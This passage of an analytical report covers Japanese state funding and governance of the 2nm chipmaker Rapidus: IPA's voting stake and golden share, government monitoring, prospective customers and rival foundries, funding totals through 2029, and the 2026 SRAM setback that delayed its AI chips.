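Jiji Press reported slightly higher figures in February, saying the state's share of the votes could rise to as much as 40 percent if Rapidus got into trouble, and to 60 percent after the second payment. Rounding is the simplest explanation. The two figures cannot both be exact if IPA paid the same price per share in both rounds, because no private investor joined in June. At that price, the private shares would be worth 150 billion yen if 100 billion yen bought exactly 40 percent, but about 167 billion if 250 billion yen bought exactly 60 percent.

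The founders may have paid a different price in 2022, but a lower price would not explain the gap, because it would have given them more shares for their money and pushed IPA's percentages below 36.4 and 58.8 percent.

With more than half the votes, IPA could elect and dismiss directors. Other decisions, such as mergers and changes to the articles of incorporation, require a special resolution, which takes two-thirds of the votes. Issuing new shares also requires one in an unlisted company like Rapidus, and a rescue would very likely involve new shares. METI therefore wrote into the plan that IPA should have two-thirds of the votes in an emergency, or as close to that as possible.

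IPA does not yet hold two-thirds of the shares. To reach that level, it would need twice as much as all other investors combined. Private investors hold 174.95 billion yen of shares, so IPA would need 349.9 billion yen, which is 99.9 billion more than it has. Each additional yen from private investors would raise the amount IPA needs by two yen.

The government plans to add 400 billion yen by fiscal 2029, which would bring its total to 650 billion yen (Kwon 2026, *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*). The table shows how IPA's percentage would change under different assumptions, with all shares priced the same.

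| New money from IPA (billion yen) | New private money (billion yen) | IPA's total (billion yen) | IPA's votes after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 | 58.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 350 | 66.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 350 | 56.0% |
| 400 | 0 | 650 | 78.8% |
| 400 | 150 | 650 | 66.7% |
| 400 | 830 | 650 | 39.3% |

The last row assumes that Rapidus reaches its target of 1 trillion yen from private investors. IPA would then lack even a simple majority in an emergency. Raising more private money would therefore make it harder for the state to take over Rapidus, though it would also make the company less likely to need a takeover.

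These percentages could change considerably if the state exchanges factory buildings and machines for shares, as it plans to, or if the share price changes. TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Adding ¥1 Trillion in Rapidus Support* (2025), citing Nikkei, put the value of the buildings and machines at several hundred billion yen. If they were worth 500 billion yen, IPA would have about 53 percent in the last row instead of 39 percent. If the share price doubled before the next round, new money from IPA and every other investor would buy half as many shares.

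IPA might also reach a two-thirds majority with fewer shares, because Japanese company law counts only the votes of shareholders who take part in the meeting. With its present holding, IPA could pass a special resolution after conversion if private investors with about 50 billion yen of shares, or 29 percent of the private total, did not take part.

In February 2026, Rapidus's chief financial officer, Murakami, overstated the voting power the government could gain. Asked about the government's influence, he said its share of the votes would rise to two-thirds or more if the company ran into serious trouble, according to METI's April slides. At the time, IPA could have reached only 36 percent.

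### What the golden share can block

IPA can use its golden share at any time, not only in an emergency. Some decisions need approval from a separate meeting of golden-share holders, as well as the usual approval from the board or shareholders. IPA owns the only golden share, so it can block such a decision by voting against it, abstaining or not attending.

METI's conditions list 13 subjects, which fall into five groups:

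| Group | Decisions IPA can veto |
|---|---|
| The company's existence and rules | Dissolution; changes to the articles on its purpose, governing bodies, number and types of shares, or limits on share transfers; reductions of capital; changes to what the board decides on any listed subject |
| Who owns it | Approval of share transfers; new shares and rights to acquire shares; share consolidations |
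| Who runs it | Election and dismissal of directors, if a private shareholder has at least 5 percent of the votes |
| Links with other companies | Buying shares in other companies; founding subsidiaries; mergers, splits and sales of all or an important part of the business |
| Core technology | Disposals and contracts that involve core technology and could significantly affect the business |

The 5 percent threshold for the veto over directors combines the holdings of shareholders acting jointly and excludes public bodies. The council reasoned that a private investor with less than 5 percent is unlikely to change a company's direction, so the state has little need to guard against that investor's choice of directors. The largest private holder now has about 10.5 percent, so the veto is in force. It would lapse if later funding rounds diluted every private investor to below 5 percent. IPA's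 ordinary votes would then be capped at less than 6 percent, further reducing the state's influence over the board.

METI exempted share options from the veto, so Rapidus can grant them to staff and executives within limits agreed with the government. Chip engineers are scarce, and young companies that can't match a large rival's pay often use options to compete for them.

According to METI's list, the government can veto a contract with another company only if it concerns Rapidus's core technology and could significantly affect Rapidus's business. A licence that let a foreign rival use the core of the 2nm process would probably qualify, but a contract to buy ordinary testing equipment would not. The vetoes over technology are therefore narrower than some reports suggested. TrendForce, for example, wrote that any technical partnership would need government approval.

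IPA also cannot use the golden share to make everyday business decisions, such as choosing customers, setting prices, picking suppliers or deciding whether Rapidus makes car chips before AI chips. Because the share carries only a veto, it is useful against a foreign takeover but of little help if the company needs to change.

The government's criteria for using the golden share are wider than Murakami suggested. He said it would be used when there was a problem with economic security, and was therefore unlikely to get in the company's way, but the minister can also approve a veto if a decision might make it difficult to achieve the aims of chip policy. For example, METI could block a plan to sell part of the factory to a friendly American company because it wanted the factory in Japanese hands, even if the plan raised no security concern.

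Japan had used a golden share before, at the oil and gas company INPEX. Indo cited that example at the June 2025 meeting and thought the share would be most useful after a stock market listing, when anyone could try to buy control. But Indo advised creating it from the start, so that investors would know about it before they bought in.

### How the state monitors the company

The law also gives METI powers that don't depend on shares. Rapidus must report regularly to the minister and needs the minister's approval to change its plan, according to METI's outline of the scheme. Even with the golden share, IPA can't veto a new production schedule, but the minister can refuse to approve a revised plan that contains one.

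In June 2025 officials proposed a report for each quarter, due within three months of the quarter's end. METI might not formally learn until 30 September about a problem that arose on 1 April, which is a long delay in a fast-moving development project. Officials who deal with Rapidus constantly will usually hear sooner.

The council asked METI and IPA to monitor Rapidus and brief its chip panel at least every three months. The technical checks were to cover transistor performance, yield, the speed of the production line, the design kits and work on later generations. The business checks were to cover sales, marketing, equipment purchases and competitors. METI and IPA were also to examine the accounts, the cash available to run the company, its debts relative to its capital, and the conduct of board meetings. They would judge all this against the official milestones and could ask Rapidus to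 change its plan.

The public sees little of the result. In its April 2026 progress report, METI gave exact figures for new offices and construction workers but none for transistor performance or yield. Protecting business secrets is a fair reason to withhold some figures, but it leaves the public without technical results that matter more to the project's success than the figures METI published.

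The lower house of parliament had also asked the government to publish a report roughly every three months until mass production began. Members of parliament approve the budget for each investment, so they have more power than the panel to stop the funding, but probably less technical information.

Before each new investment, METI and IPA are supposed to confirm that the plan still makes sense and that Rapidus still needs the support. According to METI's June slides, outside experts reviewed the research work and judged progress sufficient before the government approved the fiscal 2026 research budget. For the 150 billion yen share purchase, METI wrote in the same slides that the budget had passed and IPA had then paid. METI did not publish a separate assessment of whether to buy the shares.

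Some panel members thought reports were a poor substitute for a board seat. Indo said a duty to report every three months was very weak, and wanted the state to appoint outside directors who would check that the company was soundly run without interfering in its daily work. Mori, the panel member from Japan Industrial Partners, agreed that a shareholder who only receives quarterly reports can't see much of what goes on inside the company.

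Nohara, the METI bureau chief, worried that if the state took a board seat, private investors would demand seats too, and asked where to draw the line. Indo answered that the company's articles could fix the number of directors, and shareholders could nominate them according to the size of their stakes. Indo added that METI presses Japanese companies to improve their governance, so it would need a good reason to exempt Rapidus.

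The council left open the option of a state-appointed director and told the government to keep monitoring the board's membership. Rapidus promised to meet the governance standards expected of a listed company, centred on outside directors. This may protect shareholders in general, but those directors have no particular duty to protect taxpayers' interests.

### Who is in charge?

Critics worry that the arrangement leaves nobody clearly responsible. Doi, a professor at Keio University, told Nikkei, according to Asia Business Daily, that joint public and private investment had often led to irresponsible governance, and that Rapidus needed to make clear whether the government or the private sector was leading. Minoru Shimamoto of Hitotsubashi University was less concerned, arguing that the state could not control every aspect of management even if it took the lead, and that success would depend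 on the company's own decisions.

Murakami replied that the shares already settle the matter. In normal times private investors have more than 80 percent of the votes and lead the company, and in a crisis the state steps in. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said much the same, explaining that the state held a golden share for security and had limited its votes so that Rapidus could make decisions quickly as a private business.

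This division is clear on paper but less convincing in practice. The private investors have 88.5 percent of the votes but supplied only 41 percent of the share capital, and a far smaller part of the total funding including research money. Most of them put in a few billion yen and have other reasons to stay on good terms with METI. They have little incentive to spend time challenging the managers, and even the largest of them can't outvote the rest. IPA, which has the most money at stake, has agreed to hold back.

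The managers could therefore have no owner willing and able to correct them until the company is close to insolvency. Meanwhile, METI can influence them through research contracts, plan approvals and the annual budget without taking formal responsibility for their decisions. Doi's concern seems justified on this point. Shimamoto is also right that no division of votes would give Rapidus the knowledge to make a working chip, and a board full of officials might well have decided more slowly.

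Giving IPA votes in proportion to its investment would make responsibility clearer, but it would also put Rapidus under state control while the company was still looking for its first large foreign customers. A state-appointed director would be a smaller change. It would give taxpayers a regular view of the company from inside without adding to IPA's votes.

### The American stake in Intel

The United States funded its stake in Intel differently. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake, according to Intel's announcement of 22 August. The $8.9 billion came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, whereas IPA's money was additional to Rapidus's research funding.

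The American government's shares in Intel carry votes, but it agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It received no board seat and no special right to information. IPA has a similar percentage of the votes at Rapidus and made no promise to side with the managers. It also has the golden share and the right to settle deadlocks, and it could gain a majority in an emergency. The United States obtained none of these powers at Intel.

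Both governments wanted to avoid losing chip manufacturing. IPA could veto a sale of Rapidus's factory. The United States instead received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price, for another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only within five years and only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent. If the market price were then $40, the government could buy at half price and the other shareholders would bear the loss, which gives them a reason to oppose a sale of the foundry business.

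The difference in control is partly due to the kind of company each government was buying into. Intel was a large listed company with products, customers and thousands of shareholders, and the United States could sell its shares on the stock market. Rapidus had no commercial production, and IPA cannot sell its shares on a stock market until the company lists.

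## April to October 2026: customers, competitors and the next money

Rapidus is unlikely to reach the stock market without customers. In April 2026 METI reported that the company was talking to more than 60 companies and had reached rough price estimates with about 10 of them. None had committed to buying in volume by July, according to James. The government approved another year of research funding in April, and by October METI was planning to buy more Rapidus shares for 400 billion yen.

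### Sixty talks and ten estimates

A rough estimate does not bind the customer or the foundry. The customer describes the chip it has in mind and how many it might want, and the foundry gives a likely price. The customer still has to study the design kit, pay for a test chip, measure it and finish a full design before it orders anything. METI did not say how many of the 60 companies had reached the test chip stage.

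The timetable explains part of the delay. Ishimaru estimates that a chip takes about three years from idea to product, so a company that waited for the production kit before starting would have its chip around 2030. A company that wants wafers from the first months of production has to design with the early kit, and few will risk that with an important product.

Koike forecast in February that customers would start making announcements in the second half of 2026 and that their number would grow from 2027, according to METI's April slides. Many of the companies in the talks wanted chips for AI and other heavy computing, and others wanted them for robots. The AI companies need the high-performance design kit, which is now late.

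METI's panel reviewed Rapidus's progress on 3 April with the company present. It closed that part of the meeting to the public to protect trade secrets, according to METI's minutes. As a result, taxpayers, who have largely paid for the factory, know almost nothing about demand for it beyond the round numbers 60 and 10.

### The companies named so far

The earliest named partner was Tenstorrent, a North American designer of AI processors, which agreed in November 2023 to develop 2nm technology with Rapidus for AI in devices outside data centres. In January 2025 two Japanese companies, the AI processor designer Preferred Networks and the data centre operator Sakura Internet, signed a basic agreement with Rapidus. Together the three could design, make and operate an AI chip in Japan. Neither deal is an order, although METI lists both among the project's milestones, the first as a collaboration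 and the second as a basic agreement.

METI's list also includes two suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, the American companies whose software most chip designers use. Rapidus needs them because designers are unlikely to adopt a process that their usual software doesn't support.

Fujitsu and IBM Japan have the most concrete plan. In April NEDO, a state agency, decided to give about 76 billion yen to their joint project to develop AI chips, and The Nation reported that the two companies were expected to have Rapidus eventually make the chips. Both companies own Rapidus shares. If Fujitsu invested the 20 billion yen that Nikkei reported, NEDO's support for the project is nearly four times Fujitsu's investment in Rapidus.

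The project is weak evidence of commercial demand, because public money pays for both the factory and part of the customer's design. But the subsidy does address a real obstacle. A company has to spend heavily on a 2nm design before it sells any chips, and it will hesitate to do so for a process nobody has used.

Fujitsu is also a demanding customer, because its engineers will be able to compare whatever Rapidus offers with a 2nm chip they know well. That chip is the computing part of MONAKA, Fujitsu's 144-core server processor, which is due for release in 2027. The American chip company Broadcom began shipping the 2nm chip in February 2026, earlier than expected. Rapidus was still running trial wafers then, so another foundry must have made it.

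The government is trying to create demand more widely. An official told the April panel meeting that a 161.7 billion yen item in the fiscal 2025 budget was for chip design, not Rapidus itself. In November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to consider creating new markets through public purchasing, including defence procurement. 横山 (2026), in *〈政府出資は4000億円へ〉国の強力支援を正当化する｢究極の顧客｣､ラピダスが挑む2ナノ半導体量産化という高い山*, also reported that defence-related demand was a prospect.

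Defence orders could justify the project on security grounds, but they would use little of the factory's capacity. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 640 chips of one square centimetre. If half of them work, one lot of 25 wafers yields 8,000 working chips, which may be enough for an entire class of military equipment.

### TSMC, Samsung and Intel

Rapidus plans to enter a market where three much larger companies already make chips of this class.

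| Foundry | 2nm-class production | Reported or planned output (wafers a month) | Named customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Since late 2025 | 45,000 to 60,000 extra from three planned factories | AMD, among many |
| Samsung | Since late 2025 | 20,000 at its new Texas plant, possibly 50,000 | Tesla; Qualcomm in talks |
| Intel | 18A, since 2025 | Not published | Mainly Intel itself |
| Rapidus | Planned for October 2027 to March 2028 | 6,000 at first, 25,000 within a year | None in volume as of July 2026 |

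TSMC had reportedly sold all its 2nm capacity for 2026 by the time METI prepared its April slides. Its three extra factories in Taiwan would cost about 300 billion Taiwan dollars each. In January it bought about 900 acres next to its Arizona site of about 1,100 acres. It has not said which generation of chips it will make there, but a large 2nm plant in the United States would weaken Rapidus's appeal as a supplier outside Taiwan.

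By the time Rapidus starts production, TSMC will have been making 2nm chips for about two years. TSMC also plans to begin producing an improved version, N2U, in 2028. Designs made for N2P, an earlier version, can also be used for N2U, according to METI's June slides. A TSMC customer can therefore get a better chip without starting the design again, but would have to redo much of it to move to Rapidus.

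Samsung is the more useful comparison, because it too is trying to win customers from TSMC. It may convert its whole plant in Taylor, Texas, from the planned 4nm generation to 2nm, but how much equipment it installs depends on orders. Tesla has signed a contract worth about $16.5 billion that runs to 2033. METI found no confirmed reports of other new customers, only Qualcomm's statement in January that it was in talks. Samsung has made advanced chips for decades and put gate-all-around transistors into production before TSMC, so if it is slow to find customers even when TSMC is full, Rapidus should expect to be slower.

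Intel may gain a large partner in Terafab, a project that Elon Musk announced in March 2026. Terafab is meant to make and package processors and memory at one site in Texas for Musk's companies Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Intel joined in April, and Musk has suggested that Terafab will use 14A, Intel's next process. SpaceX has filed plans for a $55 billion factory, more than Rapidus expects to spend in total. The chips are for cars, humanoid robots and AI data centres in space. Rapidus wants to sell to much the same markets, so it could lose some of its largest potential buyers to Terafab.

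### How many customers Rapidus needs

Rapidus plans to start by producing 6,000 wafers a month, 10 to 13 percent of what TSMC's three extra factories alone might add. A factory that small doesn't need many customers, as long as they are the right kind.

If Rapidus made only one-square-centimetre chips for cars and half of them worked, 6,000 wafers a month would yield about 23 million working chips a year, more than two for every car Toyota builds. At 25,000 wafers a month, it would make about 96 million, roughly one for every car built in the world. Most cars don't need a 2nm chip, and robots sell in far smaller numbers. Cars and robots could give Rapidus its first products, but they are very unlikely to use the factory's full capacity.

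Large AI processors use up wafers much faster. A wafer has room for about 90 chips of six square centimetres, and at a 30 percent yield only 27 work. The starting output would then be just under 2 million chips a year, all of which one big cloud company could buy. This is probably why Rapidus's business plan put designers of custom AI chips first.

### The case that AI demand leaves room

METI's June slides list several large contracts for such chips, all from April 2026. Companies measure these deals by the electricity the chips will draw. Anthropic reserved about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's AI chips from 2027 and up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's. Meta extended its partnership with Broadcom to 2029, starting with more than 1 gigawatt. An earlier Anthropic contract covered up to a million Google chips and more than 1 gigawatt, or roughly a kilowatt per chip.

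At that rate, the three April deals come to about 9.5 million chips. Rapidus would need almost five years to make them at its starting output, or a little over one year at 25,000 wafers a month. The estimate is crude because many AI processors contain several large chips and not all of these will be 2nm. But it shows that Rapidus's output is small compared with demand, so the company could survive on orders that would be minor for the larger foundries.

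Nvidia may tighten the market further. It has usually chosen manufacturing processes one or two generations old for its biggest processors, because they give better yields. It now appears to plan to use A16, one of TSMC's newest processes, for a processor due in the second half of 2028 or later. Analysts at the bank UBS expect 2nm-class products to make up 70 to 90 percent of Nvidia's AI systems in 2028. If Nvidia takes a large share of TSMC's output, smaller designers may have to wait, and Rapidus could offer them small batches quickly. Koike said in February that the market was moving towards this model and that Rapidus would keep putting speed ahead of volume.

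The growth in chip sales will help Rapidus less than the overall market figures suggest, because most of it comes from memory chips and Rapidus will make logic chips. In May the industry's statistics body, WSTS, forecast that world chip sales would grow by about 90 percent in 2026, to $1.5 trillion. It expects memory sales to grow by 250 percent and logic sales by 37 percent, which is still very fast.

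### The case that customers will stay away

The same contracts can also give customers a reason to avoid Rapidus. Google, Amazon and Meta have promised chips for particular years, and with chips in short supply, a late or faulty delivery would leave expensive data centres standing empty. So although the shortage makes a second supplier more attractive, a company in that position has a strong reason to pay TSMC more, or to wait for it, rather than rely on a factory that has never shipped a product.

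A smaller chip designer has less to lose in total, but it may have only one product. If its chip from Rapidus fails, it could miss a whole product generation. Rapidus can reduce this risk with low prices or free test chips, but this would increase its losses in its first years.

The sceptics have the better evidence so far. Rapidus still had no volume customer in July 2026, although the market was about as favourable as it gets, with TSMC's capacity full and AI spending rising throughout the first half of the year. Its lack of a finished design kit is a fair excuse only until the kits are out.

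The best evidence that the market has room for Rapidus would be an order, with money paid in advance, from a foreign company that had covered its own design costs. A TSMC customer that redesigned an existing product for Rapidus would be nearly as convincing. Further basic agreements and further chips designed with NEDO's money would be weak evidence.

Orders at Samsung's Texas plant will also indicate whether customers are willing to leave TSMC. If the plant stays at 20,000 wafers a month for lack of orders while TSMC is sold out, customers evidently prefer waiting to switching, and Rapidus is in serious trouble. If it gets enough orders for 50,000, customers are willing to switch, though Samsung will have taken some of the orders Rapidus hoped for.

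### Another 631.5 billion yen of research

Outside experts reviewed Rapidus's work for NEDO in March, and in April METI approved up to 631.5 billion yen for fiscal 2026. Of this, 514.1 billion is for making chips and 117.4 billion for packaging. The ceiling is about 21 percent lower than the previous year's, probably because Rapidus had already bought much of the equipment for its pilot line.

Rapidus must use the chipmaking money mainly to release the production design kit, test its fast production system on the pilot line, and reduce defects per unit of area to a target for the year, which METI has not published. Koike said in April that the company was on track to reach its goals for quality and yield as fast as possible. For packaging, Rapidus is to test its processes on the pilot line and develop standard connections between 2nm chips and memory. Some of the money goes to subcontractors,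 including DNP, which is also a Rapidus shareholder.

The grant equals about 94 percent of the 673.8 billion yen that the fiscal 2026 budget provided for METI's main chip research programme. The programme also supports other companies' work on materials, equipment and chip design, partly with money left from earlier years. If Rapidus needs more than planned, those projects may get less.

In June, Nation Thailand mentioned about 300 billion yen planned for research in fiscal 2027 alongside news of the share purchase. This money is separate from any investment in shares.

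### Turning the factory into shares

The government still has to carry out its plan to exchange NEDO's factory in Chitose for Rapidus shares. Rapidus would normally have to pay a prefectural tax on acquiring the building, at a standard rate of 4 percent of a factory's assessed value. For a hypothetical assessment of 200 billion yen, the tax would be 8 billion yen. Reuters reported that METI asked on 31 August for this and related taxes to be reduced or waived. Relief from the prefectural tax would cost Hokkaido revenue, though the prefecture also stands to gain most from the factory.

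The exchange brings Rapidus no cash, but it gives the company ownership of buildings and machines, which strengthen its balance sheet and which it might offer to banks as security. It also turns taxpayers' past spending on research into something the state could one day sell.

### Why the banks want more shareholders' money

Rapidus wants to borrow about 2 trillion yen, mainly to expand production. In September, 横山 cited press reports that Japan's three largest banks were considering loans of about that size, but the banks had not announced any. Kwon explained in October that the banks would want Rapidus to have more share capital before lending to it.

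The equity ratio, the share of a company's assets funded by its shareholders, shows why. Rapidus has about 425 billion yen of paid-in capital. If it borrowed 2 trillion yen today and had no losses or other debts, its equity ratio would be about 18 percent. Another 400 billion yen from the state would raise it to 29 percent, and contributed assets worth 500 billion yen would then raise it to about 40 percent. The real figures will be lower because Rapidus will make losses in the meantime.

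State guarantees would reassure the banks more directly. If they covered 80 percent of 2 trillion yen in loans, the state could have to pay up to 1.6 trillion, more than six times what it has spent on shares. Only the unguaranteed part of the loans would then be much evidence of the banks' confidence in Rapidus.

### The 150 billion and the 400 billion

In August METI requested 150 billion yen to buy more Rapidus shares in fiscal 2027. The request is part of a 400 billion yen plan through fiscal 2029, which the government disclosed on 19 October to a subcommittee of the Fiscal System Council, which advises the finance minister. Tuoi Tre News reported that the plan allots 150 billion yen in fiscal 2027, 150 billion in fiscal 2028 and 100 billion in fiscal 2029.

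Two other reports of the plan are easy to misread. Kwon described 250 billion yen of new investment, counting only fiscal 2028 and 2029 and treating the 150 billion as already planned. The 400 billion yen in 横山's headline is a separate figure, the state's total after fiscal 2027, which adds the 150 billion it has requested to the 250 billion it has paid.

METI paid for the first two purchases from the ordinary budget, but it has requested the third from the Fiscal Investment and Loan Program, through which the state sells bonds and puts the money into loans and investments that it expects to get back. METI argued that Rapidus was closer to becoming a working business and therefore more likely to produce a return. The delay to Rapidus's AI chips has since weakened that argument. If the shares lost their value, the state would still have to repay the bonds.

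The cabinet usually settles the next year's budget in late December, and parliament votes on it by March. The 150 billion yen was therefore still a request in early December 2026, and the sums for the two later years were only intentions.

### Public support to December 2026

The table lists the share purchases, which the government has paid for, separately from the research ceilings, which are the most that Rapidus may receive for each year's work. METI has not published how much of each ceiling it has paid out.

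| Support (billion yen) | Fiscal year | Paid | Approved, up to | Requested or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | 2022 to 2025 | | 1,722.5 | |
| Research funding | 2026 | | 631.5 | |
| Research funding | 2027 | | | about 300 |
| Shares | 2025 | 100 | | |
| Shares | 2026 | 150 | | |
| Shares | 2027 | | | 150 |
| Shares | 2028 | | | 150 |
| Shares | 2029 | | | 100 |
| Total | | 250 | 2,354 | about 700 |
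| Factory and equipment exchanged for shares | Not fixed | | | No new cash; value not set |
| Guarantees on bank loans | Not fixed | | | For loans of 2,000 or more; cover not set |

Paid and approved support together come to 2.604 trillion yen. The Japanese broadcaster NHK reported a rounded total of 2.6 trillion in June, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews. The Nation's April total of 2.454 trillion was lower because the government had not yet made its second share purchase. 横山's figure of about 3 trillion yen by fiscal 2027 is also consistent, since it includes that year's planned research funding and the requested shares.

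Private investors have put in 174.95 billion yen, so the state has paid or approved about 15 yen for each private yen. The government's wider programme for chips and AI is meant to use 10 trillion yen of public support to bring about more than 50 trillion yen of total investment over ten years. At the April meeting Yamori, a panel member from Kobe University, asked whether this meant that private companies had to invest 40 trillion yen, or 4 yen for each public yen. The official in charge said it did, and that investment by suppliers and other businesses around a factory would count. Even counting that investment, Rapidus would need to attract more than 10 trillion yen of private money to match that ratio on the support it already has.

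## November and December 2026: the memory-cell setback and the delay of AI chips

On 10 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had not yet made working SRAM cells, the memory circuits inside nearly every processor. The government had disclosed its plan to buy another 400 billion yen of the company's shares three weeks earlier. On 3 December, Rapidus postponed production of its high-performance AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later. It still plans to start making standard 2nm chips by March 2028.

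### What the sources said and what Rapidus confirmed

Many outlets repeated the memory story within a day, but they were mostly relaying Bloomberg. AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026) found that Electronics Weekly and the Chinese site IT之家 cited Bloomberg, and 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026) cited it too, so the number of articles adds little to the story's credibility. The story relies on people familiar with the work, who asked for anonymity because the information was not public.

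The table separates their claims, mostly as 东方财富网 relayed them, from the company's public statements.

| Subject | Anonymous sources | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | No usable SRAM, although the schedule required it by summer 2026 | Research details are confidential |
| Schedule | At least months behind, with engineers under great pressure | Still aiming to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 |
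| Clean room | Recurring trouble with dust and particles | Research details are confidential |
| Outlook | May succeed in the end, perhaps after years of delay | Outside experts reported in September that the research was progressing |

Rapidus gave this reply after the story appeared, and EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026) reported its main points on 11 November. The chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, had also said in October that the project was on schedule, without giving details, but none of these statements establishes whether the memory works.

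Jiji Press soon reported that Rapidus was also struggling to raise its yield and that production would probably slip into fiscal 2028, according to *スクープ！／ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026) in the Japanese business magazine FACTA. FACTA wrote that Rapidus and METI denied the reports. It added on 15 November that the process design kit had problems too. Less than three weeks later, Nikkei reported that the high-performance kit was late, so FACTA was at least partly right.

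金融界 wrote that Rapidus had not made a single kind of SRAM cell that worked normally, while 东方财富网 wrote only that it had not achieved stable production of SRAM. The second account is more plausible, because a line that has made working transistors since July 2025 has probably produced a few cells that hold a bit, although a few cells are of no use to a customer.

### Why a memory cell is harder than a transistor

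An engineer tests a transistor by changing the voltage on its gate and checking that the current switches on and off. The transistor can be somewhat stronger or weaker than planned and still pass. An SRAM cell works only if its six transistors also have the right strengths relative to one another.

In a memory cell that holds a 0 on its left side and a 1 on its right, a "pull-down" transistor keeps the left side near zero volts. To read the cell, the processor charges a wire on each side and switches on the two access transistors, which connect the wires to the cell. Current from the left wire raises the voltage on the left side. If the access transistor is too strong compared with the pull-down, the voltage rises far enough to flip the right side to 0, and reading the cell destroys the bit.

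Writing, by contrast, requires a strong access transistor. To change the 1 on the right side to a 0, the processor connects that side to a wire at zero volts, and the access transistor must overpower the "pull-up" transistor that maintains the 1. The access transistors therefore have to be weaker than the pull-downs but stronger than the pull-ups, and changes that make reading safer tend to make writing less reliable.

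Designers can choose the right transistor strengths, but manufacturing adds random differences. If one silicon sheet comes out slightly thicker than its neighbour, or the gate metal varies by a few atoms, two transistors with the same design switch at different voltages. These differences average out in large transistors. As a rule of thumb, a transistor with a quarter of the gate area has twice the random variation. Designers use very small transistors in SRAM because they need so many, so this variation affects SRAM more than most circuits.

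The parts of a memory cell are also packed closer together than those in most of the chip. The cell contains both types of transistor, which need different gate metals, and a slight error in the boundary between the metals can spoil either transistor. A misplaced contact can connect two points that should stay apart. The largest cell the law allows in a qualifying chip measures about 137 nm on each side. A dust particle 100 nm across would cover about two-fifths of it.

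The last difficulty is the number of cells. Suppose random differences shift each cell's balance by an amount that follows a bell curve, and a cell fails when the shift exceeds 120 millivolts in the wrong direction. The table shows what happens to a memory of 500 million cells, or about 62 megabytes.

| Standard deviation of the shift | Chance that a cell fails | Average number of failed cells | Chance that every cell works |
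|---|---|---|---|
| 20 millivolts | 1 in 1 billion | 0.5 | 61% |
| 24 millivolts | 1 in 3.5 million | 143 | almost zero |
| 30 millivolts | 1 in 32,000 | about 16,000 | almost zero |

These voltages are invented, and real cells can fail in several ways, but failure rates in real cells are also sensitive to variation. In this example, increasing the variation by 20 percent, from 20 to 24 millivolts, makes failures about 290 times as common. Spare cells could replace the failed ones in many chips with 143 failures, but not in chips with 16,000.

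Even at 30 millivolts, an engineer who tested only 1,000 cells would find no failures, and so miss the problem, about 97 percent of the time.

### How foundries learn from memory

Foundries put large blocks of SRAM on their test wafers long before they make a customer's chip, partly because it helps them find defects. Every cell has an address, so a test machine can write a 0 and a 1 to each cell, read each value back, and map the cells that failed.

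The pattern of failed cells often points to the cause. A single failed cell suggests a fault in one of its transistors, and two failed neighbours suggest a bad shared contact. If a whole row fails, the wire that selects the row is probably broken. A cluster may come from a dust particle. Engineers can then cut the wafer at the failed cells and examine it under an electron microscope. A fault in ordinary logic is much harder to locate because it may show up only as a wrong answer after the signal has passed through thousands of other transistors.

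The map is most useful when nearly all the cells work, because then the few failures stand out. If Rapidus doesn't have usable memory, its engineers may learn less from each wafer, even though the pilot line delivers wafers quickly.

Lost months also mean fewer rounds of improvement. If each round of making and analysing wafers takes 70 days, Rapidus would have had time for six full rounds between July 2026 and October 2027. A delay until December would leave time for only four, though running experiments in parallel would reduce the loss.

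Unfinished memory can also delay customers' designs. Foundries usually give designers ready-made memory blocks along with the design kit, and designers need to know how fast each block runs and at what voltage it becomes unreliable. Rapidus can calculate these limits in advance, but it needs measurements from working memory to confirm them.

### The phased schedule of 3 December

Rapidus told Reuters on 3 December that it would start production in phases. Some chips would start in the fiscal year ending in March 2028 and others in the year ending in March 2029 or later, according to البيان's *«رابيدوس» اليابانية تؤجل إنتاج بعض رقائقها المتقدمة إلى 2029* (2026). A spokesperson explained that chip designers kept raising their technical requirements because AI was advancing so quickly.

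Nikkei gave more detail the same day. Rapidus now expects to release the standard kit as early as the start of 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). Nikkei also expected Rapidus to make only limited numbers of standard chips in fiscal 2027 and to start full-scale production in fiscal 2028 or later.

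Reuters and Nikkei described the old plan differently. Reuters reported that Rapidus had meant to develop a single kit that met every customer's needs before starting production. Nikkei reported that Rapidus had always planned two kits, both due by March 2027. The official plan listed only a "production design kit", which is consistent with either account.

| Official milestone | Official date | Position after 3 December | Assessment |
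|---|---|---|---|
| Production design kit | October 2026 to March 2027 | Standard kit in early 2027, high-performance kit around 2028 | Standard kit on time, high-performance kit late |
| Start of 2nm mass production | October 2027 to March 2028 | Standard chips on the old date, AI chips in April 2028 or later | Kept for standard chips, missed for AI chips |
| End of the NEDO chipmaking project | October 2027 to March 2028 | No new date reported | Unclear, because work on AI chips may continue |
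| Start of advanced packaging | April to September 2028 | No new date reported | Unclear, because AI chips need it most |
| Positive operating cash flow | Around fiscal 2029 | Target unchanged | Harder to reach |
| Stock market listing | Around fiscal 2031 | Target unchanged | Harder to reach |

Whether Rapidus has kept the mass-production milestone depends on what counts as mass production. METI listed only the start of 2nm production, without specifying a minimum number of wafers or a type of chip. A small run of robot chips in March 2028 could satisfy that wording but would fall well short of the business plan, which had put custom AI chips first.

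The high-performance kit could be about 10 to 21 months late, because "around 2028" might mean January or December of that year. The standard chips give a rough idea of when AI chips could enter production. If the standard kit comes out between January and March 2027 and production starts between October 2027 and March 2028, the gap is 7 to 14 months. With the same gap, AI chips would enter production between August 2028 and February 2030.

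Even 14 months is a short time to design and make a complex chip, so the first customers for either kind of chip will probably have to start with an unfinished kit.

### Demanding customers or a difficult process?

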